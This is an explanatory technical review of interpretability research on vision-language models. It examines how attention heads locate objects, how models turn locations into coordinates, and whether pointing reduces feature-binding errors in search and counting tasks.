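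A head meets the pointer criterion on a trial when its total attention on the target photograph is higher than on any other. In the 4B and 8B versions of InternVL3.5 and Qwen3-VL, the best head succeeded in 86.6 to 92.2 per cent of cases, compared with 18.3 per cent expected by chance. The best head was head 10 of layer 21 in all four models.

For the writer criterion, the researchers trained a small retriever for each head. One linear layer maps the head's output, a vector of 128 numbers, into a 256-dimensional space, and another maps an average of each photograph's image tokens into the same space. Training moves the head's output closer to the target photograph and away from others in that space. They then tested whether the retriever ranked the target first among 1,200 photographs that it hadn't seen in training. For the best heads, it did so in 47.2 to 59.5 per cent of cases.

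In each model, the top 100 pointer heads and the top 100 writer heads had 35 to 47 heads in common, compared with about nine for two random sets. Among heads with similar pointer scores, the writer scores at the 90th percentile were about four times those at the 10th. This is direct evidence that heads that point about equally well can differ greatly in what they pass on.

Park, Yu and colleagues tested which heads the models need using Visual Haystacks, a benchmark with questions such as whether the photograph with a sofa also contains a bottle. They set the outputs of chosen heads to zero from the mention of the sofa to the end of the prompt. On average across the four models, removing ten or more heads that met both criteria lowered accuracy the most. They repeated the test on LLaVA-OneVision-7B, which, like Molmo-7B-D, uses Qwen2. The table gives the change in its accuracy, in percentage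 points, relative to removing the same number of random heads.

| Photographs | Accuracy with all heads (%) | Heads removed | Both criteria | Pointer only | Writer only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 76.1 | 5 | −12.3 | −1.1 | −0.3 |
| 2 | 76.1 | 30 | −21.3 | −13.2 | −1.7 |
| 5 | 68.5 | 5 | −10.0 | −0.5 | +0.3 |
| 5 | 68.5 | 30 | −15.6 | −7.5 | −0.5 |
| 10 | 63.7 | 5 | −6.9 | −1.3 | +1.3 |
| 10 | 63.7 | 30 | −8.8 | −1.7 | +1.0 |

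The effects shrink as the number of photographs grows, partly because the intact model's accuracy is already closer to the 50 per cent expected from guessing. Removing heads that met both criteria did the most damage in all 30 combinations of photograph count and number of heads removed that the researchers tried on this model.

The pattern is less uniform in the four main models. In InternVL3.5-8B, when there were five or more photographs, removing 25 or 30 pointer-only heads did at least as much damage as removing heads that met both criteria. In Qwen3-VL-8B, removing pointer-only heads did little more damage than removing random heads.

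The comparison also doesn't fully separate the effects of pointing and writing, because the researchers removed the best pointers in each group first. In InternVL3.5-8B, the first five heads that met both criteria rank 1, 2, 3, 4 and 7 as pointers, while the first five pointer-only heads rank 5, 6, 12, 13 and 15. The heads that met both criteria may matter more partly because they point better. Comparing heads with equal pointer scores but different writer scores would isolate the effect of writing. The random heads are also a lenient control, because they came from the whole model.

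### Information that the model doesn't use

Removing writer-only heads had almost no effect, even though a retriever could identify the right photograph from their outputs. The retriever is a probe, a small model trained to recover information from a network's internal states. A probe learns weights for that task, but the layers that receive the head's output have fixed weights that may respond to something else.

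Suppose a head's output is (3, 1) when the target is on the left and (3, −1) when it is on the right. A probe can learn to read only the second number and will then always identify the target's side. But a later layer that reads only the first number receives 3 in both cases, so the location has no effect on that layer. Even when later layers respond to the location, other heads may make up for the loss if this head is removed.

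The writer scores suggest that many heads pass on information that can identify the target. Using the median head's output, the retriever found the target in 7.7 to 10.1 per cent of cases, depending on the model, which is about a hundred times the chance rate of 1 in 1,200. To test whether a model uses this information, researchers could change only the part of the head's output that the probe reads and check whether the model's answer changes accordingly.

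### When the location is right and the click is wrong

A model can contain the correct location and still write the wrong coordinates. In *Interpreting Vision Grounding in Vision-Language Models*, a 2025 NeurIPS workshop paper, Neo, Zheng and colleagues studied UI-TARS 1.5 7B, a VLM that operates a computer by writing commands such as a click at specific pixel coordinates. They told it to click on a coloured square in a grey image of 476 by 476 pixels. The square exactly filled one 28-pixel patch, and they tested five colours in each of the 289 patches, for a total of 1,445 images.

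The model clicked on the correct patch in 28.6 per cent of cases and on the patch directly below it in 57.9 per cent. This implies an error rate of 71 per cent, although the paper's abstract gives approximately 50 per cent.

Neo and colleagues trained linear probes to recover coordinates from the model's internal states at the two tokens just before the first digit (a marker that opens the coordinates, and a bracket). Around layer 14, the probes recovered the square's true position with an average error below 10 pixels, less than half a patch. Probes trained to recover the coordinates the model would write had an error of 16 to 20 pixels. Another probe predicted whether the model would click one patch too low, with a balanced accuracy of 80 per cent in late layers, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

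The researchers also copied internal states between two images with the square in different places. Copying at the opening marker in layers 21 to 25, or at the bracket in the last two layers, strongly affected the first digit. The model's probability for the digit it would write rose sharply only in those last two layers, even when the digit was wrong. They concluded that the model represents both the correct and the incorrect location, and that late layers select the incorrect one.

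There is strong evidence that the correct location is present, but weaker evidence that the incorrect one has its own representation. Most wrong clicks landed exactly one patch too low, so a probe that recovered only the true position could estimate the clicked position by always adding 28 pixels to the vertical coordinate. For the 92 per cent of clicks that landed on the correct patch or one or two patches below it, the average vertical error of this estimate would be about 10 pixels. The actual probes had larger errors, so they needn't have read a separate representation of the wrong location. The probe for low clicks might also have relied on the square's position or colour, if the model makes more errors with some positions or colours.

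It is also unclear whether late layers corrupted the location the probes recovered, because the model may never have used it. The results do show that correct localization inside a model doesn't guarantee correct digits. *Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Data Visualization Understanding by Vision-Language Models* (2025) found a similar gap in three models that had trouble listing objects' coordinates. Linear probes recovered the positions from the image encoder with 100 per cent accuracy, but did worse on the language model's layers. Even if a search head in Molmo attends to the right object and passes on its position, later layers can still write the wrong number.

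### Reading a head through the final decoding layer

Instead of training a probe, researchers can read a head's output with the matrix that the model itself uses to choose words. This unembedding matrix has one row $u_q$ for each token $q$ in the vocabulary. Leaving out the final normalisation, a head's direct contribution to that token's logit is

$$\ell_q = u_q \cdot (W_O\, o_i)$$

If the result is much higher for 7 than for 3, the head directly raises the model's score for 7 relative to 3. Applying the matrix to a model's intermediate states is called the logit lens. Neo and colleagues used it to track the digits' probabilities across the layers.

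Basile, Maiorca and colleagues (2025), in *Head Pursuit*, extended this method from single examples to a whole dataset. They collect a head's contributions to the residual stream across many examples in a matrix $R$, with one row per example, and choose the token whose direction matches them best overall:

$$p = \arg\max_q \sum_{s} \big|\, u_q \cdot R_s \,\big|$$

They then fit the original contributions as closely as possible with the tokens chosen so far, replace $R$ with the part this fit leaves unexplained, and repeat. This produces a short list of tokens that together describe the head. For one head in layer 30 of Mistral-7B, a text-only model, the first five tokens were 9, 1, 3, 7 and "five".

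To find heads for a given topic, Basile and colleagues restricted the matrix to words about that topic and ranked heads by how much of the variation in their outputs these words explained. They tested the selected heads by reversing the sign of their outputs. In LLaVA-NeXT-7B, doing this to 16 heads selected for colour removed almost all colour words from captions, while a standard measure of caption quality stayed above 80 per cent of its original value. As controls, they used ten random sets of heads matched by layer.

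The results for numbers are the most relevant to pointing. Reversing heads selected on images of handwritten digits or house numbers also made the model worse at recognising traffic signs, many of which show numbers. Some heads may therefore help produce numbers in several tasks. A pointing model might need such heads to write coordinates even if they don't help find the object.

The method may be less suited to search heads. In Molmo, several layers follow layer 19, and its heads may pass on a location in a form that doesn't resemble any digit until later layers process it. Applying the unembedding matrix would then reveal nothing useful even if the output contained an exact position. For LLaVA-NeXT, the researchers also averaged head outputs over the image tokens, whereas a search head's output matters at the tokens where the model writes coordinates.

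### From an attended location to written digits

Evidence from other models suggests that the conversion to digits happens late. In *Readout ≠ Recovery*, Juanico (2026) asked Qwen3-VL-4B to draw boxes around objects and ranked the 2,560 numbers in its final internal state by how much they contributed to the coordinate tokens. Juanico then changed one layer at a time, raising every value below −0.5 to −0.5 in the top-ranked half of these positions. Up to layer 24 of 36, this did not lower the share of objects that the model located correctly, which was about 59 per cent. The same change lowered the share by 3.4 percentage points in layer 32, 6.9 in layer 33 and 17.2 in layer 34.

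This fits a late conversion, but the intervention is hard to interpret. In layer 34, applying the change to all 2,560 numbers caused a drop of only 0.4 points. If the top half had lost information that the model needed, changing all the numbers should have done at least as much harm. Part of the 17.2-point drop may therefore come from disturbing the balance between the two halves. Earlier layers showed no effect, but they may store location in other parts of the vector.

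*How VLMs Plan What's Next* traces the step from a location to an answer in Qwen3-VL-8B, which had to name a letter in the picture. Patching the queries of 32 heads in layers 19 to 34 at the colon before the answer made the model name the letter at the new location in 74.0 per cent of cases. Patching random heads from the same layers never had this effect. Some of the heads were different when the model had to report a shape or a drawn object. Reporting a coordinate may require yet another set, because a coordinate describes the location itself rather than something visible there.

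A search head's output in Molmo may contain a position that later MLPs convert into a number, or it may redirect later heads so that they extract the position. It could instead carry a description of the object, such as its colour, that later heads match against the image. The model may also use different routes for the first digit and later digits.

Path patching, which lets a change in one component reach only chosen later components, could separate these routes. The researcher would start with two objects, A and B, whose horizontal coordinates begin with different digits. Just before the model writes A's first digit, the researcher gives the search heads the outputs they would have with their attention on B. The resulting causal mediation score is the total effect. Three further runs would repeat this replacement with different parts of the model held at their normal values:

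| What can respond to the replaced output | Imaginary change in favour of B's digit |
|---|---|
| Only the final decoding layer | 0.3 |
| The decoding layer and later MLPs | 1.2 |
| All later components, with later heads' attention to the image held fixed | 1.5 |
| All later components without restriction | 6.0 |

With these numbers, the search heads would have most of their effect by changing where later heads attend in the image. If the change in the second row were already close to 6.0, later MLPs would be converting the search heads' output into digits without any further reading from the image. The numbers would be only a rough measure of the routes' relative importance, because components can interact.

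A further experiment would test whether the output contains a position. The researcher would train a probe to recover the object's horizontal position from the search heads' outputs, then change only the part of those outputs that the probe uses, so that the probe's estimate moves 10 units to the right. If the model used that part as a position, the coordinates it writes should also move by about 10 units, for both red and blue cups. If they didn't move, the probe would have found a position that the model doesn't use.

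## Whether serial attention explains better answers

Haputhanthri and colleagues explain the benefits of pointing as a series of causal steps. In their account, objects that share a colour or a shape have overlapping representations, the overlap draws attention to distractors, and the model then mixes up the objects' features. Training the model to point makes it attend to one object at a time, which removes the interference and improves the answers. The evidence is good that representations overlap and that answers improve, but weaker for the steps in between.

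### Overlapping representations

To find out how Qwen2.5-VL represents combinations of features, Haputhanthri and colleagues made pictures that each contained one coloured letter. Four colours and four letters gave 16 combinations, and each combination appeared once in every cell of a 9 by 9 grid. For each combination, the researchers averaged the vector of the image patch containing the letter over the 81 pictures. They correlated the 16 averages with one another, which gave a 16 by 16 similarity matrix for each layer, and averaged these matrices across layers.

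They compared the result with two idealised matrices. If a model had a separate code for every combination, each combination would resemble only itself, so the matrix would have ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. If it had shared codes for colours and shapes, two combinations with one feature in common would have intermediate similarity. The table shows how strongly each model's matrix correlated with each ideal.

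| Model | Shared features | Separate codes |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.93 | 0.63 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 0.83 | 0.56 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.62 | 0.46 |

The shared-feature matrix also fitted better throughout the layers of all three models.

The figure of 0.63 doesn't mean that Qwen2.5-VL partly uses separate codes, because the two idealised matrices resemble each other. Suppose the intermediate similarity is 0.5. Each row of the shared-feature matrix then has one entry of 1, six of 0.5 and nine of 0, while each row of the separate-code matrix has one entry of 1 and fifteen of 0. The covariance of the two matrices is 3/64 and their variances are 3/32 and 15/256, so their correlation is

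$$r = \frac{3/64}{\sqrt{3/32 \times 15/256}} \approx 0.63$$

A model with perfectly shared codes would therefore also score 0.63 on the separate-code matrix.

The diagonal raises all of these correlations, since every average correlates perfectly with itself. A stricter test would use only the 120 pairs of different combinations and measure whether the 48 that share a feature are more alike than the 72 that don't. Gemma's result is the least clear, because a correlation of 0.62 accounts for only 38 per cent of the variation in its matrix. Some of the rest may arise because blue is closer to purple than to red, a difference the idealised matrices don't include.

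Each picture contained a single object, so the analysis can show overlap but not interference between objects. Averaging over 81 positions also removes most of the location information that could keep two similar objects distinct. Assouel and colleagues found that VLMs use locations in the picture as indices that link an object's features, whatever those features are. A green T and a green L in different places may therefore overlap less than the matrices suggest.

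### From overlap to interference

Overlap can misdirect attention because a head compares its query with each key through a dot product. Imagine a query for a green T that gives a key 2 points for green and 2 for T. The target scores 4, a distractor with one of these features scores 2, and any other distractor scores 0. In a display with one target, 33 distractors that share a feature and 16 that don't, the softmax gives the target

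$$\frac{e^4}{e^4 + 33e^2 + 16} \approx 0.17$$

of the attention. The 33 similar distractors together receive 0.78. With separate codes, all 49 distractors would score 0 and the target would receive 0.53. The number of objects matters too, because with only three similar distractors and one other, the target would receive 0.70 even with shared codes.

Shared codes need not cause interference, though. If all the scores were twice as large, the target in the 50-object display would receive 0.62 of the attention. A head with larger differences between its scores could therefore find the target in one step.

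Haputhanthri and colleagues measured attention in Qwen2.5-VL before it learned to point, using 50 to 60 displays of 50 objects each. Their measurements fit this calculation, but would also fit a search guided by features. If attention to similar distractors causes errors, it should be higher in the displays that the model gets wrong than in those it gets right, but they don't report this comparison.

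The evidence linking shared features to wrong answers is behavioural. In *Understanding the Limits of Vision Language Models*, Campbell, Rane and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4V, GPT-4o, Gemini Ultra 1.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet search displays with 4 to 50 distractors. When colour alone identified the target, all four models were always right, however many distractors there were. When the target was a green L among red Ls and green Ts, accuracy was about 90 per cent with five objects and dropped substantially as the number of objects increased. The number of objects alone can't explain the errors.

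The researchers had the same models describe scenes with varying numbers of "feature triplets". A triplet is three objects in which one pair shares a feature and another pair shares a different feature, such as a green X, a green triangle and a yellow triangle. A model that mixes up these features could report a yellow X. The models made the most errors in scenes with the most triplets. However, the error score measured how far the model's list differed from the correct one, so it included omissions as well as wrong combinations.

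Binding errors don't fully explain a related result on counting. Accuracy was high for up to five objects and dropped sharply from six onwards. It was highest when every object had its own colour and shape, and lowest when all the objects were identical. Identical objects have no differing features to combine wrongly, so those errors must come from failing to represent the objects separately, which is a broader problem than attaching the wrong colour to a shape.

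### Training models to point

To test whether pointing removes these errors, Haputhanthri and colleagues fine-tuned copies of Qwen2.5-VL to answer either directly or after pointing to objects and describing them. For the search task, they trained the models on 2,000 displays of 50 coloured letters, each with at most one target. They then tested them on ten target combinations that had never been targets in training, with 1, 2, 10, 30, 40 or 50 copies of the target and 50 displays for each number. Both models were almost perfect with one target. With more targets, which should make the task easier, only the pointing model remained accurate.

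The researchers conclude that the direct model relied on statistical regularities in the training displays. That is plausible, but the direct model's failures aren't clearly binding errors, because a display with 50 targets has no distractors whose features the model could mix up. The pointing model also describes fewer objects as targets are added, because it stops at the first target it finds. With $k$ targets placed at random among 50 objects, it describes $51/(k+1)$ objects on average, which is 25.5 for one target, 4.6 for ten and 1 for fifty.

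All of these test conditions contain a target, so a model that always answered "true" would pass them. Displays without a target would be a harder test of binding. If a model mistook one distractor in a hundred for the target, it would wrongly report a target in 39 per cent of displays with 50 distractors.

In the counting task, the models were trained on pictures with up to ten objects and tested on pictures with 11 to 15. The researchers also trained them on objects with medium diversity in colour and shape and tested them on high diversity, or the reverse. The pointing model generalised well each time, while the direct model's accuracy fell to zero for the larger counts. But fine-tuning included no answer above ten, so the direct model may have learned to choose only among the answers in its training data. Its failure would then come from a limit on its output and wouldn't show that the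 objects' features had interfered with each other.

Both models did worse on real photographs. After training on 21,699 photographs with one to ten objects, the pointing model again did better than the direct model on photographs with 11 to 15 objects, but both did poorly even within the training range.

The pointing model also received far more information in training. In the search task, the direct model learned from 2,000 true-or-false answers. Assuming half of the displays contained a target, the pointing model learned from about 75,000 descriptions of single objects, each with a location. The extra information could have improved its recognition of colours and shapes regardless of how it attends.

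Serial attention doesn't obviously explain why the trained model attended less to distractors in the search displays. A model that checks objects one by one attends to about 24 distractors before it reaches a single target, so its average attention to distractors over the whole answer should be high. The paper doesn't specify which text positions it averages over. If it averages over the question, the drop would mean that training improved the selection the model makes before it writes any points, which is not serial.

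### Which part of the format helps

Haputhanthri and colleagues trained further models on counting to find out what makes the pointing format work.

| Format | What the model writes before the count | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Pointing | Coordinates, then shape and colour, for each object | – |
| No coordinates | The same list with dots in place of the numbers | Whether locations matter |
| Description first | Shape and colour, then coordinates | Whether the location has to come first |
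| Shuffled | The pointing format with objects in random order | Whether a fixed order matters |
| Dots alone | A row of dots | Whether extra output tokens are enough |
| Long prompt | Nothing, but the prompt explains the task fully | Whether extra prompt tokens are enough |

The pointing format gave the highest accuracy, and Gemma-3-12B and LLaVA-1.5-7B showed similar trends. Longer prompts didn't make direct answers as accurate as pointing. The model without coordinates still wrote a numbered list of descriptions, so its lower accuracy suggests that giving locations helps beyond listing, numbering and describing the objects.

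The description-first format is the most informative control because it contains the same information as the pointing format in a different order. The model writes each object's shape and colour before its location. The lower accuracy of this format fits the idea that a written location helps the model attend to one object while describing it. This result is harder to explain if coordinates serve only as a record of visited objects, because in both formats the model has written the coordinates of all previous objects before it starts on the next one.

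The researchers infer that coordinates placed before the description improve binding, but they scored these formats by the final count. A model could describe a blue square and a red circle as a red square and a blue circle and still count two objects. Comparing the written descriptions with the pictures would directly measure the rate of binding errors, which the paper doesn't report.

### An independent test of pointing

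Alghisi, Rizzoli and colleagues (2026), in *Getting to the Point*, compared direct answers with pointing in four models, using coloured shapes on a black background. They trained on pictures with 1 to 9 objects and tested on 10 to 18. In a separate experiment with photographs, they trained on 1 to 10 objects and tested on 11 to 20. They scored the pointing models on both the written count and the number of points listed. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

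| Model | Shapes: direct | Shapes: written count | Shapes: number of points | Photos: direct | Photos: written count | Photos: number of points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 31.7 | 19.5 | 81.7 | 2.2 | 1.0 | 31.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 31.9 | 46.5 | 94.8 | 8.8 | 25.7 | 33.5 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B | 31.1 | 72.4 | 92.1 | 12.6 | 15.7 | 16.3 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 45.4 | 97.3 | 98.1 | 18.8 | 25.9 | 31.0 |

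The direct models still got some answers right beyond the training range here, so complete failure there isn't inevitable. Pointing clearly helped the models find more objects, but it didn't always improve the answer. In Qwen2.5-VL-3B, the written count matched the number of points for only 20.6 per cent of the pictures of shapes and was less accurate than the direct answer. A search mechanism could explain the good lists of points, but the models still have to turn each list into a count.

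Alghisi and colleagues also trained models to write an X in place of each coordinate pair. These models still scored above 97 per cent on one to nine objects, but on 10 to 18 their accuracy was 61 to 91 percentage points lower than with coordinates. Drops this large are possible only if the comparison uses the number of points, not the written count. If so, all four models did worse when they wrote Xs than when they answered directly, so listing objects without locations seems to have hurt accuracy on large counts.

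Once the list of coordinates is complete, the models barely need the picture to count. When the researchers supplied the correct coordinates with a black image, accuracy on one to nine objects changed by no more than 1.2 points. Removing one pair of coordinates from the list lowered accuracy by 82 to 94 points. Better counting may thus come partly from having a written record, which can help even if the model sees no object more clearly. Serial attention could still explain how the model gets the coordinates right.

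Another of their experiments fits the serial account more closely. They replaced the vectors of all image tokens, one layer at a time, with those from a picture with a different number of objects, and checked whether the answer changed. In the direct version of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, pictures with more objects tended to influence the answer up to later layers. In the pointing version, the influence ended at about the same layer regardless of the count. One would expect this if the direct model has to handle all the objects in one pass and the pointing model spreads the work over many tokens. However, Qwen2.5-VL-3B used about the same number of layers for all counts above one even when it answered directly.

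Writing points one at a time doesn't reliably protect a model from distractors. Alghisi and colleagues trained models on pictures with up to three distractors, then asked them to count blue stars among as many as nine distractors. With pointing, InternVL3.5 and Qwen2.5-VL-7B remained almost perfect. As distractors increased, the other two models lost accuracy faster with pointing than with direct answers, and with nine distractors only about 70 per cent of their lists had every point right. Eight of the 23 kinds of distractor were blue or star-shaped. Comparing errors on these with errors on the other 15 would show whether sharing a colour or shape with the target caused the errors, but the researchers report only averages over all kinds.

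Without training, telling models to point often lowers their accuracy. On pictures with one to nine objects, the instruction raised the accuracy of Molmo-7B-O, a model related to Molmo-7B-D, from 53.1 to almost 100 per cent. It left Qwen2.5-VL-7B almost unchanged and lowered the other three models by 9 to 24 points. *Give the Model a Finger* (2026) reports similarly mixed results with simple pointing tools, which let one VLM count fifty dots exactly but left most others no better or worse.

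Models can also improve at search without learning to point. In *Visual Structures Help Visual Reasoning*, Izadi, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2025) attribute binding failures to parallel processing and try to reduce them by adding simple spatial structure to the picture. In an earlier version, *Visual Structures Helps Visual Reasoning* (2025), this raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score on three-dimensional search scenes from 0.80 to 0.86. Such gains support the view that separating objects better helps, but they don't show that search heads have to do the separating.

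### Testing the search heads directly

All the training experiments change what a model learns to write, and Haputhanthri and colleagues updated all of the model's weights during fine-tuning. Training could have strengthened the search heads, improved shape recognition and taught the model to convert locations into digits, all at the same time. The better answers might depend on any of these changes. Serial attention could be a by-product of learning to write coordinates and contribute little to the descriptions.

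Masking the search heads lowered accuracy in Qwen2.5-VL, but the paper doesn't state whether this was the original model or the one trained to point. The trained model seems more likely, because the original was extremely poor at counting by pointing and would have had little accuracy to lose if that was the task. In either case, lower accuracy doesn't show that binding errors returned, because the masked model may have missed objects or written wrong coordinates.

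A direct test would be to mask the search heads in the pointing-trained model and count binding errors in its descriptions. Researchers would match each description to an object by its coordinates, then check whether any wrong colour or shape belonged to another object in the scene. Guessing would also produce some of these errors. If a scene contains three of six possible colours, a wrong colour picked at random will belong to another object 40 per cent of the time. A much higher share would indicate that the model is mixing features. If serial attention prevents binding errors, masking the search heads should raise this share more than masking layer-matched random heads does, especially in scenes with many feature triplets.

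Masking could still cause errors just by depriving the model of visual information. Researchers could avoid this by steering the search heads to divide their attention between two objects while the model describes one of them, much as Gandikota and Bau steered heads to a single panel. The heads would still read from the picture, but from two objects at once. Suppose the model has written the coordinates of a blue square and the heads also attend to a red circle. If the model then writes "red square" or "blue circle" more often, and these errors increase as more attention goes to the circle, that would be direct evidence that attending to one object at a time keeps its features together.
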